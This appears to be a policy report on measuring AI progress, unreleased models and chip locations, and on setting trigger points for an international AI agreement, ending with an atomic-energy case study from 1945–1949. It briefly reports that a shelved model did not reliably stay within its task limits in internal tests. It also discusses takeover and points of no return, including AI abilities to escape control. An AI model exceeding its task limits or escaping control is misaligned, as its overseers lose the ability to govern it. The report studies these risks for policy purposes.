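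METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. METR then corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

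METR has since extended the set, and published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The May warning therefore applies to the old tasks. But analysts shouldn't simply join new readings to old ones. When METR last changed its tasks, for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

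Harder tasks also don't solve every problem with the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

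ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times would affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or nearly five months of progress. A threshold based on METR's data should therefore use the trend rather than a fixed number of hours. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

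A long horizon on test tasks may also overstate what agents do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on those tasks is therefore a few hours at most, whereas METR's figure for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The technology writer Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizon charts badly overstate current abilities.

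METR also says that its own tasks are self-contained and easy to score. This may make its measure misleading for some dangers but not others. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, so METR's tasks are a fair guide to how well AI can do it. Choosing a new research direction has no such test, so OpenAI's data are more relevant there, though they are self-reported.

### Models, chips and uses that nobody counts

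The most serious omission from public trackers is models that companies train but don't release. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI later released Astra 6.2, as the newsletter writer Zvi mentions in *AI #196*, but the public record has a gap where 6.1 would be.

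Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found three internal models at Anthropic that were better than any available to the public. Leaving out such models can hide a change in the rate of progress. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump in April followed by progress at the old rate. With the internal models added, the rate appears to have roughly doubled.

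Adoption figures also miss how heavily laboratories use their own AI. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth. Microsoft's method would count each of these researchers as one user, the same as someone who asked for a few recipes that quarter.

Outsiders often learn how a company uses AI internally only from the company itself. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached it. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR later found that the pace of progress had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic's and METR's claims may both be true, since they refer to different months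 and METR's range is wide. Anthropic invited the check, but the public had only the company's judgement until November.

Even an accurate map of chip locations can mislead, because companies rent chips across borders. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where a Shanghai company would use them. A map of locations and a list of owners would both put those chips under Indonesia. Someone assessing China's computing power would also need a record of who uses them.

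Military and intelligence sites are harder still to check, because their owners have legal reasons to hide them. In November 2025 Amazon announced up to $50 billion of new data centres for the US government, some of them for secret work. They would have about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, enough to power about a million H200 chips. The public doesn't know how much of that capacity will serve the armed forces or what will run there. Rivals would have to trust what the US government tells them, and Barnett points out that governments may be unwilling to let anyone track chips at military sites.

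Almost nothing is known about the open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July became public because the company chose to disclose it. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one download can supply a thousand servers, and a single automated test can inflate the count by a thousand.

### Failing when governments most need a reading

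Companies are most likely to hold back the models that frighten them, so public trackers tend to miss the models that a government would want to know about. If all the leading companies held back their next models for six months, the best public score would stop rising. AI progress would appear to have slowed, and open-weight models would seem to be catching up.

Chip data could fail in a similar way. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity. The untracked share would then grow fastest just before an agreement.

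Trackers also run short of staff when developers release many models at once. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model and doesn't promise to test them all. In August its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. An analyst should record the date of the last reading as well as its value, and investigate if no new reading appears for a long time, because carrying the old value forward assumes that nothing has happened.

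### Correcting the open-weight lag for unreleased models

The usual measure of open-weight lag starts when a company releases a closed model, although the capability existed earlier. If L is the measured lag and the company held the model for a time h after training it, the first open-weight equivalent appears L + h after training ended.

There is some evidence for the value of h. Anthropic finished training one of METR's three internal models in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and had not released it when METR's report came out on 5 November, so h is more than three months for that model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Other models come out faster, so three months is a reasonable central value but not an average.

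Adding three months increases the lag on Epoch's stricter measure from six months to nine. The full range of measurements shifts from 4–10 months to 7–13 months.

The correction is less reassuring than it looks, because it moves the start of the count to an earlier date without delaying the open-weight model. A government that relies on public announcements still gets six months' warning, and only one with access to the laboratories gets nine. The correction is also too large for open developers who rely on distillation, because they can't copy a model's answers until customers can use it.

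A change in h can also produce a false trend. Suppose the time from the end of training to an open-weight equivalent stays at seven months, but closed companies start holding their models for four months before release instead of one. The measured lag falls from six months to three. Anyone who saw only the public figures would conclude that open developers had halved the gap, even though closed companies were only waiting longer to release.

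### What each tracker covers

In this table, "well" and "poorly" are judgements of how well a tracker measures an indicator, and a dash means the tracker doesn't measure it.

| Indicator | Epoch AI | METR | Microsoft | Anthropic Economic Index | Stanford AI Index | Chip maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in large, known data centres | Well | – | – | – | Poorly | Poorly |
| Smuggled, rented and military chips | Poorly | – | – | – | – | – |
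| Compute needed for a dangerous model | Poorly | – | – | – | – | – |
| Capability of released models | Well | Poorly | – | – | Poorly | – |
| Capability of unreleased models | – | Poorly | – | – | – | – |
| Developers near the frontier | Poorly | – | – | – | Poorly | – |
| Number of AI agents | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dependence | – | – | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | – |
| Rivalry | – | – | – | – | – | – |
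| Political will | – | – | – | – | Poorly | – |

The easiest missing data to collect would come from a short notice that companies file for every frontier model they finish training, whether or not they plan to release it. The notice would give the date, the training compute and the scores on a fixed set of tests. Companies already have the date and the compute, and they run similar tests for their own use. They could file the notices confidentially with a government testing institute, which would publish only the best score and the average time companies hold a model before release.

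OpenAI has partly done this by publishing the perplexity of its models, including its next internal one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but notes that perplexity doesn't reflect anything developers do after pre-training and is hard to compare across companies. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 is barely better than GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier and is far less capable. A notice would therefore need scores on practical tasks too.

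If the nine developers near the frontier each trained ten such models a year, they would file 90 notices, few enough for a small office to check against the companies' computing records.

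## Setting thresholds and deciding when to act

Once a government has measured an indicator, it still has to decide which reading should make it act. The answer depends on how the window for coordination would close.

### Three shapes of loss

Some losses are sudden and permanent. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, thousands of people may have copies by the next day, and no amount of money can reverse that. A testing standard could have prevented the release at little expense. For losses of this kind, governments need to choose a threshold in advance, with a margin for error, and act when it is reached without reopening the argument.

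Other losses happen gradually, as coordination becomes more expensive. Suppose that inspecting a data centre costs $1 million a year, that there are 200 to inspect, and that their number grows 30% a year. The annual bill passes $1 billion after about six years, but crossing that figure changes nothing by itself. A government needs to set a budget, the most it is willing to pay each year for the agreement. If the bill exceeds the budget, the government can raise the budget, and doubling it covers another 2.6 years of growth.

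Some losses are much easier to cause than to reverse. Barnett rates the loss from better training methods as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers publish new methods every month and nobody can make the world forget them. No single paper closes the window, so a threshold for individual papers would achieve little. An ordinary budget would also be misleading, because no government can recover the margin it has lost. It is better to treat the remaining margin as a fixed allowance that is never replenished. In the earlier example of an unmonitored 16-chip cluster, a dangerous model needed 2,500 times as much compute as the cluster could supply in a year. If methods improve sixfold in a year, that margin falls to about 420 times, and it stays there even if all research then stops.

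### Losing the chance before the catastrophe

A point of no return may pass without anyone noticing. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defined it as the day when people trying to reduce the risks of AI lose most of their ability to do so. He thinks this could happen years before an AI controls anything, and gives three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and competitors will release their own before anyone can persuade them not to.
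- Fairly weak AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while their abilities improve faster than safety research.
- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that governments can't take the risk seriously.

None of these would look like a disaster when it happened. Kokotajlo accepts that people may lose influence over several years instead of all at once, which would make the second and third examples closer to a gradual loss that is hard to reverse than to a sudden event. The date also depends on who is acting and what they can do. A government that can close data centres has more time than a research group that can only publish warnings, so any definition of a point of no return should specify the parties as well as the agreement.

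Economic growth would be a poor warning sign because nobody can know in advance whether it will accelerate before or after the point of no return. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the abilities that let an AI escape control may differ from those that speed up the world economy, and may take a different amount of time to have their effect. He compares this with European colonialism, in which European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't accelerate much until around 1850. He allows that the order could be reversed for AI, with growth accelerating years before the point of no return, in which case growth figures would give a warning.

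### The trigger-point rule

The rule for a trigger point is a subtraction:

trigger point = expected date of the point of no return − time to negotiate the agreement and build its verification

In the 16-chip example, the cluster could train the dangerous model after 1.9, 4.4 or 7.1 years, depending on how fast training methods improve. If an agreement takes two years to set up, the trigger point has already passed in the fastest case, but is 2.4 years away in the middle case and 5.1 years away in the slowest.

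Two years is optimistic. Of the four arms treaties below, all of which included inspections, only New START was that quick.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Signed | First inspections | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russia, long-range nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | April 2010 | April 2011 | 1.9 years |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet Union, medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 | 6.6 years |
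| START I (US and Soviet Union, long-range nuclear weapons) | June 1982 | July 1991 | March 1995 | 12.7 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (worldwide) | 1980 | January 1993 | June 1997 | About 17 years |

New START was quick partly because both sides had practised inspections for over a decade under START I. Inspectors of AI chips have no such experience, and their instruments are still prototypes. On the other hand, the slower treaties were held up by walkouts, the collapse of the Soviet Union and, for chemical weapons, the need to negotiate among dozens of countries. Governments might also move faster if they were frightened.

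| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Model within reach | Trigger point with a 2-year lead time | Trigger point with a 6.6-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | In 1.9 years | About a month ago | 4.7 years ago |
| 6 | In 4.4 years | In 2.4 years | 2.2 years ago |
| 3 | In 7.1 years | In 5.1 years | In 6 months |

If an agreement takes as long as the INF Treaty did, even the slowest estimate leaves only six months to spare. Shortening the lead time therefore helps as much as delaying the point of no return by the same amount, and governments may find it easier.

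A government that applies the rule using the expected crossing time can act too late. If the three crossing times are equally likely, their average is about 4.5 years, and a government with a two-year lead time would start in 2.5 years. It would finish too late in two of the three cases, though only by a few weeks in one of them. A government that can accept a 10% risk of being late should instead subtract its lead time from the date by which there is a 10% chance that the point of no return has passed.

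Some losses could happen in any year, so there is no date to count back from. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone closes the window by releasing a dangerous model. The chance that the window is still open after three years is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

Subtracting the lead time from the average time until the window closes fails badly when the risk is constant. With a 20% risk each year, the average is five years (1/0.2), and it remains five years for as long as the window stays open. A government with a two-year lead time would calculate that it should start in three years, and it would get the same answer every year until the window closed. If it started today, it would have a 64% chance of finishing in time (0.8²). If it waited three years, the chance would be 33% (0.8⁵). Waiting makes sense only if it brings something worth that loss, such as knowledge that would greatly improve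 the agreement. The 20% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.

### Whether a warning will come first

Barnett concludes that there are "no reliable indicators" that would warn governments before a point of no return. Nobody can yet measure, for example, whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He therefore advises governments to act early rather than wait for a warning.

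Research on other complex systems offers a test of his claim. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser for years while underwater plants keep it clear, then suddenly turn murky. Cutting the fertiliser back to its earlier level doesn't make the water clear again. In a 2009 *Nature* article, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed possible warnings of such tipping points. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) includes a version of the review as a chapter.

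The main warning is critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Dakos shows this with a simple equation:

dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b)

Here x is the state of the system, a is its normal state, b is the point beyond which it runs away (with b greater than a), and γ sets the speed. A small disturbance ε, measured from the normal state, shrinks according to

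dε/dt = −γ(b − a)ε

As conditions worsen, b moves towards a and the rate of recovery falls to zero. Suppose γ is 1 and time is in days. A disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in half a day when b − a is 2, but takes ten days to do so when b − a is 0.1. The correlation between one day's reading and the next rises from 0.14 to 0.90. Disturbances also accumulate, so the variance of the readings grows about fivefold if the daily shocks stay the same size.

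Real systems sometimes behave this way. Dakos reports that correlation rose before all eight abrupt climate changes he and others examined. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and watched a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

The climate study began with changes already known to have happened, so it can't show how often the signal appears when nothing follows. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, found classes of systems that always give the signals and never tip. Systems can also tip without a warning. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, the signals suit only one of at least four kinds of tipping, the kind in which slow change wears away a system's stability.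 *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which researchers could rarely detect thresholds.

AI fits the theory worse than lakes do, because the mathematics assumes a system that stays near a steady state while conditions change slowly. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, doubts that even the climate qualifies, because greenhouse gases are rising faster than the deep ocean can adjust. AI has no steady state to return to, and some of its inputs grow severalfold each year. Lohmann also points out that nobody can check a method for predicting man-made climate tipping points against earlier cases, and the same is true of AI.

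The data series is also too short. Quarterly readings since the start of 2023 give about sixteen points, so the error on a correlation is around 0.25 either way, and a measured rise from 0.3 to 0.6 could easily be noise. People also react to what they measure. Dakos notes that when traders find a predictable pattern in financial markets, they profit from it until it disappears. Governments that stockpiled chips ahead of an expected ban would similarly distort chip data.

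Recovery time may still be useful for relations between governments, which do suffer repeated shocks. Analysts could record how long Washington and Beijing take to resume talks after each dispute. Lengthening delays would suggest that the next dispute might end contact altogether, although a handful of disputes can't prove a trend.

Barnett is therefore right that no general alarm exists, but his claim is too broad if it covers every loss. Although estimates of the 16-chip crossing time differ by five years, they still rule out some plans. His claim fits dangerous capabilities best, since developers often can't predict what a new model will do.

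### Objections to acting early

False alarms can do harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a window is about to close. An indicator catches 90% of these cases, but also gives an alarm in 10% of the other years. It will give an alarm in 14% of years, and only about a third of those alarms will be real. If a false alarm led to a freeze on AI development, people would needlessly lose better medicines and products, and governments would find it harder to persuade anyone the next time. In February 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of any. The delay did little harm, but sceptics still bring it up when companies call a model dangerous.

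An early agreement may also regulate the wrong thing. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Less than a year later, OpenAI's first reasoning model showed how much a model could improve by running longer before answering, which a training compute threshold doesn't measure. Biden's successor revoked the order with a signature, but changing a treaty usually requires every party to agree. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little is a version of this objection, as is Collingridge's dilemma, in which people learn what a technology does only after it has become hard to change.

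Others fear concentrated power. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, mainly Washington and Beijing would decide who may train a large model. Companies that already had strong models could keep selling them, while newcomers couldn't train rivals. A government that wanted to suppress opponents could also use records of where every chip is and what every leading researcher is working on. These risks are a reason to care about who controls the inspectors and whether courts can overrule them. But an unrestricted race could also concentrate power, if one company or country won it.

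Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience instead. They argue that nobody can attach trustworthy probabilities to AI catastrophes, so governments should prefer policies that help in many possible futures. Defences can work without anyone knowing who trained a model. For example, a bank that confirms large transfers by telephone can stop a fraud whether the criminals used an open model, a stolen one or none. Restrictions can make society brittle, because if only a few companies may build strong models, everybody relies on those few, and a single leak defeats the whole policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and this would leave time to adapt.

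Their case is strong for harms that come as many small incidents, such as fraud and most cyberattacks, because defenders can learn from each one. It is weak for harms that society can't recover from, though they doubt that AI will cause one suddenly. Resilience also takes time to build. If hospitals need ten years to replace vulnerable equipment, and open-weight models follow closed ones by about six months, the trigger for starting that work has to come long before the first dangerous model. An agreement that delayed such models would give defenders more time, so a government that favours resilience might still want one.

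### Cheap preparation and its limits

Governments can avoid most of these costs by preparing for an agreement without yet restricting anyone. Barnett's suggestions include locating existing chips, funding research on monitoring tools, requiring companies to report incidents and new capabilities, and protecting whistleblowers. Washington and Beijing could also tell each other where their large data centres are. If the danger turned out to be exaggerated, governments could stop funding most of this and lose little.

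Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and cuts the lead time for an agreement from four years to two. If the window has a 20% chance of closing each year, preparation raises the chance of finishing in time from 41% to 64%. Even if there is only a 10% chance that anyone will need the agreement, preparation is worthwhile if the agreement would then be worth more than about 43 units.

Some preparation is harder to undo than research, drafting and training. Barnett wants new chips to work only if their location is repeatedly verified. A government that could check the location of every chip might not give up that power after the danger had passed. The US government introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to record workers' earnings, but they later became a general form of identification. Governments could give such powers an expiry date, but legislatures often renew them.

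Barnett also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers, who would rent them from large cloud companies instead. This step would be fairly easy and would keep chips where inspectors can find them, but it would also strengthen some of the world's most powerful firms, as critics of concentrated power fear.

Above all, preparation doesn't keep the window open. While officials draft treaties and test instruments, training methods keep improving and developers can still release dangerous models. If the fastest estimates are right, a government that only prepares will be ready to impose a limit only after that limit has stopped working. To avoid that, it would have to restrict something sooner, on weak evidence, and accept a real chance that the alarm was false.

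### Combining the indicators

Averaging the indicators would be misleading, because an agreement usually fails if any one of its essential requirements is not met. Suppose an analyst scores five requirements of a training limit from 0 to 10, and four get a 9 while mutual inspection gets a 0. The average is 7.2, which sounds promising, but neither side could verify that the other was complying.

A better method is to keep a separate record for each agreement that lists, for every essential requirement, the latest reading with its range and date, the shape of the loss, and the trigger point or budget. The earliest trigger point sets the deadline for starting work. Conditions that are helpful but not essential belong in a separate list, so that good news about them can't offset bad news about an essential requirement.

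The chance that several requirements all hold depends on how they are related. If four requirements each have an 80% chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all four hold is 41%. If they always hold or fail together, the chance is 80%. If they tend to fail separately, it could be as low as 20%. An analyst who doesn't know how the requirements are related should report the whole range, from 20% to 80%.

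A single score can also miss the most dangerous moments. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the *Bulletin* did not move it during the crisis.

Claims that the window is "70% closed" deserve no weight unless they come with a method. The figure might mean that 70% of the available time has gone, that there is a 70% chance no agreement is possible, or that seven of ten chosen indicators have worsened. Each meaning calls for a different response, and nobody can check any of them without knowing which agreement is meant. A useful forecast can turn out wrong. An example is a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 someone will use no more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP (a year's output from sixteen H100s) to train a model that matches a named model on a named set of tests.

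## Testing the method on atomic energy, 1945–1949

For four years after July 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Governments spent much of that time discussing an international authority to control atomic energy everywhere, but never created one. This section applies the method to an agreement that would have put atomic energy under international control before a second country had the bomb. Such an agreement needed control of the world's uranium, inspectors inside the Soviet Union, an American promise to give up its bombs, and enough time to put these measures into effect.

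### From the Franck Report to the Soviet test

In June 1945, before the bomb was used, seven of the scientists working on it at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually known as the Franck Report. They warned that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, and that an arms race was certain without international control. They wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an empty place, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement required. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), they added that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start to lengthen the American lead. A government committee had recommended the attack ten days before the report.

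Political support for international control came quickly after the war. The United States, Britain and Canada called for it in November 1945, Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946. The US State Department then asked a board of five, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to work out a plan. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that the world needed a plan before the arms race gained so much momentum "that it cannot be stopped". The report is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the two officials who oversaw it.

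The board concluded that inspectors couldn't police atomic plants that belonged to national governments, because a reactor built for peaceful purposes could also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. A dangerous plant owned or run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would hold them all if the agreement collapsed. The United States would share its knowledge in stages, and the plan did not specify when the country would stop making bombs.

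President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes some of Baruch's changes to vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded swift punishment for violators and said no country should be able to veto it. He estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only twelve months if it seized one of the authority's plants.

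Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan that banned the bomb first.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority, which also owns the mines | An international authority, but private firms keep much of the mining | National governments |
| Inspection | Part of the authority's daily work | The same, beginning with a survey of uranium | A committee under the Security Council, with few details |
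| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a late stage, with no date | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | Left open | The United Nations, without a veto | Each country under its own laws, and the Security Council keeps its veto |

Baruch concentrated on the UN veto, which mattered less than he thought. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and a veto would not stop them.

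The order of concessions was a more serious problem. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union could bargain only with America's ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and uranium. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone had shown that inspection worked.

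The United States and the Soviet Union may have been unable to agree on any form of inspection. A list of Soviet atomic plants could also have served as a list of targets, and several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to prevent a Soviet bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

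In the autumn of 1946 the Soviet position seemed to soften. A scientific adviser warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, used Stalin's files to write this account in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He warns that it doesn't show Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one possible.

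On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, the vote had no practical effect. The US Energy Department's history *International Control* (OSTI) describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse. That autumn the Soviet Union offered to let a ban and controls take effect together, but it still rejected international ownership. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

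### What an observer could have read

Uranium was the obvious chokepoint. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and their analysts believed, based on prewar surveys, that the Soviet Union had little ore worth mining. Soviet ore often contained only 1 to 2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the best American-controlled ore (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). But the surveys had missed usable deposits in the Urals, which the Soviet Union was mining by 1946.

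A better indicator came from Germany that winter. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal.

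CIA analysts saw that the calcium implied two large reactors for making plutonium. But they reasoned that a project of that size would need more uranium than the Soviet Union had, so they trusted their uranium estimate and discounted the calcium. Even on their own figures this was a mistake. They estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 436 tons of uranium. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb held about 150 tons, so the shortage might have limited the size of an arsenal but couldn't rule out a first bomb.

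Knowledge had spread further than the analysts allowed for. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. The report's first edition mentioned an unexpected problem that had poisoned the American reactors, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, had the passage removed from the second. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

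Spies supplied much more, including the design of the Nagasaki bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that without espionage the first Soviet test would have come in 1951 or 1952. Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, so an observer had some reason to suspect that spies had helped the Soviet project. Yet as late as 1950 the CIA's analysts believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from penetrating the American project.

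Counting the capable states made agreement look easier than it was. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had to strike the main bargain, since Britain and Canada were likely to follow Washington. That was fewer parties than at any later time, but the two were rivals, and each judged any plan mainly by what it did for the other.

American reliance on the bomb correctly indicated that the window for coordination was closing. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and its planners counted on atomic bombs to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. The size of the arsenal was secret, but the demobilisation was public. So were the explosions of two American bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, only weeks after Baruch had offered to give up the country's atomic weapons. The arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, so disarmament would have required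 the American military to give up more each year.

Relations between the Soviet Union and the West were worsening just as visibly. In the three months before the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was finished, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

| Indicator | Reading in 1946 and 1947 | How well it served |
|---|---|---|
| Control of uranium | A near-monopoly of high-grade ore | Misled: suggested a Soviet bomb in the 1950s |
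| Industrial activity | Huge shipments of pure calcium | Warned, but analysts discounted it |
| Spread of knowledge | A published account and known spies | Warned, but analysts discounted it |
| Number of capable states | Two that mattered most | Misled: suggested an easy bargain |
| American reliance on the bomb | Troops going home, bomb tests | Warned |
| Rivalry | Disputes over Iran and Europe | Warned |
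| Political will | Declarations, a UN commission, ten votes out of twelve | Misled |

Political will was a misleading sign because nearly all the evidence for it consisted of statements, while the binding acts of the time worked against cooperation. In August 1946 Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The December vote also seemed to show overwhelming support, with 83% of the commission in favour, but the agreement couldn't work without the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that abstained.

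An analyst who had listed the essential requirements in June 1946 would therefore have concluded, correctly, that the requirements on Soviet inspections and American bombs were failing. But this isn't strong evidence for the method, because it is a single case and anyone choosing the indicators today knows how it ended.

### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

The analyst would have done much worse on the date. The errors below run from the actual test.

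| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science | September 1944 | A lead of three or four years at most | Small: the lead lasted just over four years |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Monopoly lasts a few years, and other countries may have bombs within ten | None, but the forecast is vague |
| General Groves | 1945 | Up to 20 years | Up to 16 years late |
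| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months to 4 years late |
| British intelligence | July 1948 | January 1951 | 16 months late |
| CIA | July 1948 and 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 the earliest | Nearly 4 years late, or 10 months at the earliest date |

The CIA repeated its last forecast five days before the test. Steury notes that the agency's estimates had become more precise but less accurate with further analysis. In June 1947 its analysts estimated a worst case of January 1950, only four months after the actual date, but a year later they changed the earliest date to mid-1950.

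The scientists did better with less information because they started from a simple comparison. The United States had taken about three and a half years from the decision to build a bomb to the first test. The Soviet Union had good physicists and knew that a bomb would work, so a Soviet programme that began in earnest in August 1945 might succeed in early 1949. It succeeded that August. Groves and the CIA assumed that some shortage would hold the Soviet Union back. In 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the country lacked the precision industry, the skills and the scientists, and compared it to an oxcart beside an automobile.

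Late signs also failed to change the estimate. In its July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive), the CIA mentioned that slow progress had disturbed the Soviet leadership the summer before. The first Soviet plutonium reactor had started up a few weeks before the memorandum. An American estimate from mid-1949, held by the National Security Archive, noted evidence of a finished plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that analysts might have misread the evidence or that the plant might have nothing to extract yet.

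Such errors would have mattered to a government that set its deadline by the forecast. For an agreement that took two years to set up, the trigger point was August 1947. A government that believed the mid-1953 forecast would have thought it could wait until mid-1951.

Many officials opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests because they expected none for years, which also nearly left the United States without a way to check the forecast. According to the National Security Archive, an interim network was running routinely only by the spring of 1949. Its aircraft collected the radioactive dust that revealed the August test, and Truman announced the discovery on 23 September. If the Soviet Union had tested a year earlier, the United States might not have known.

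### Whether a window ever existed

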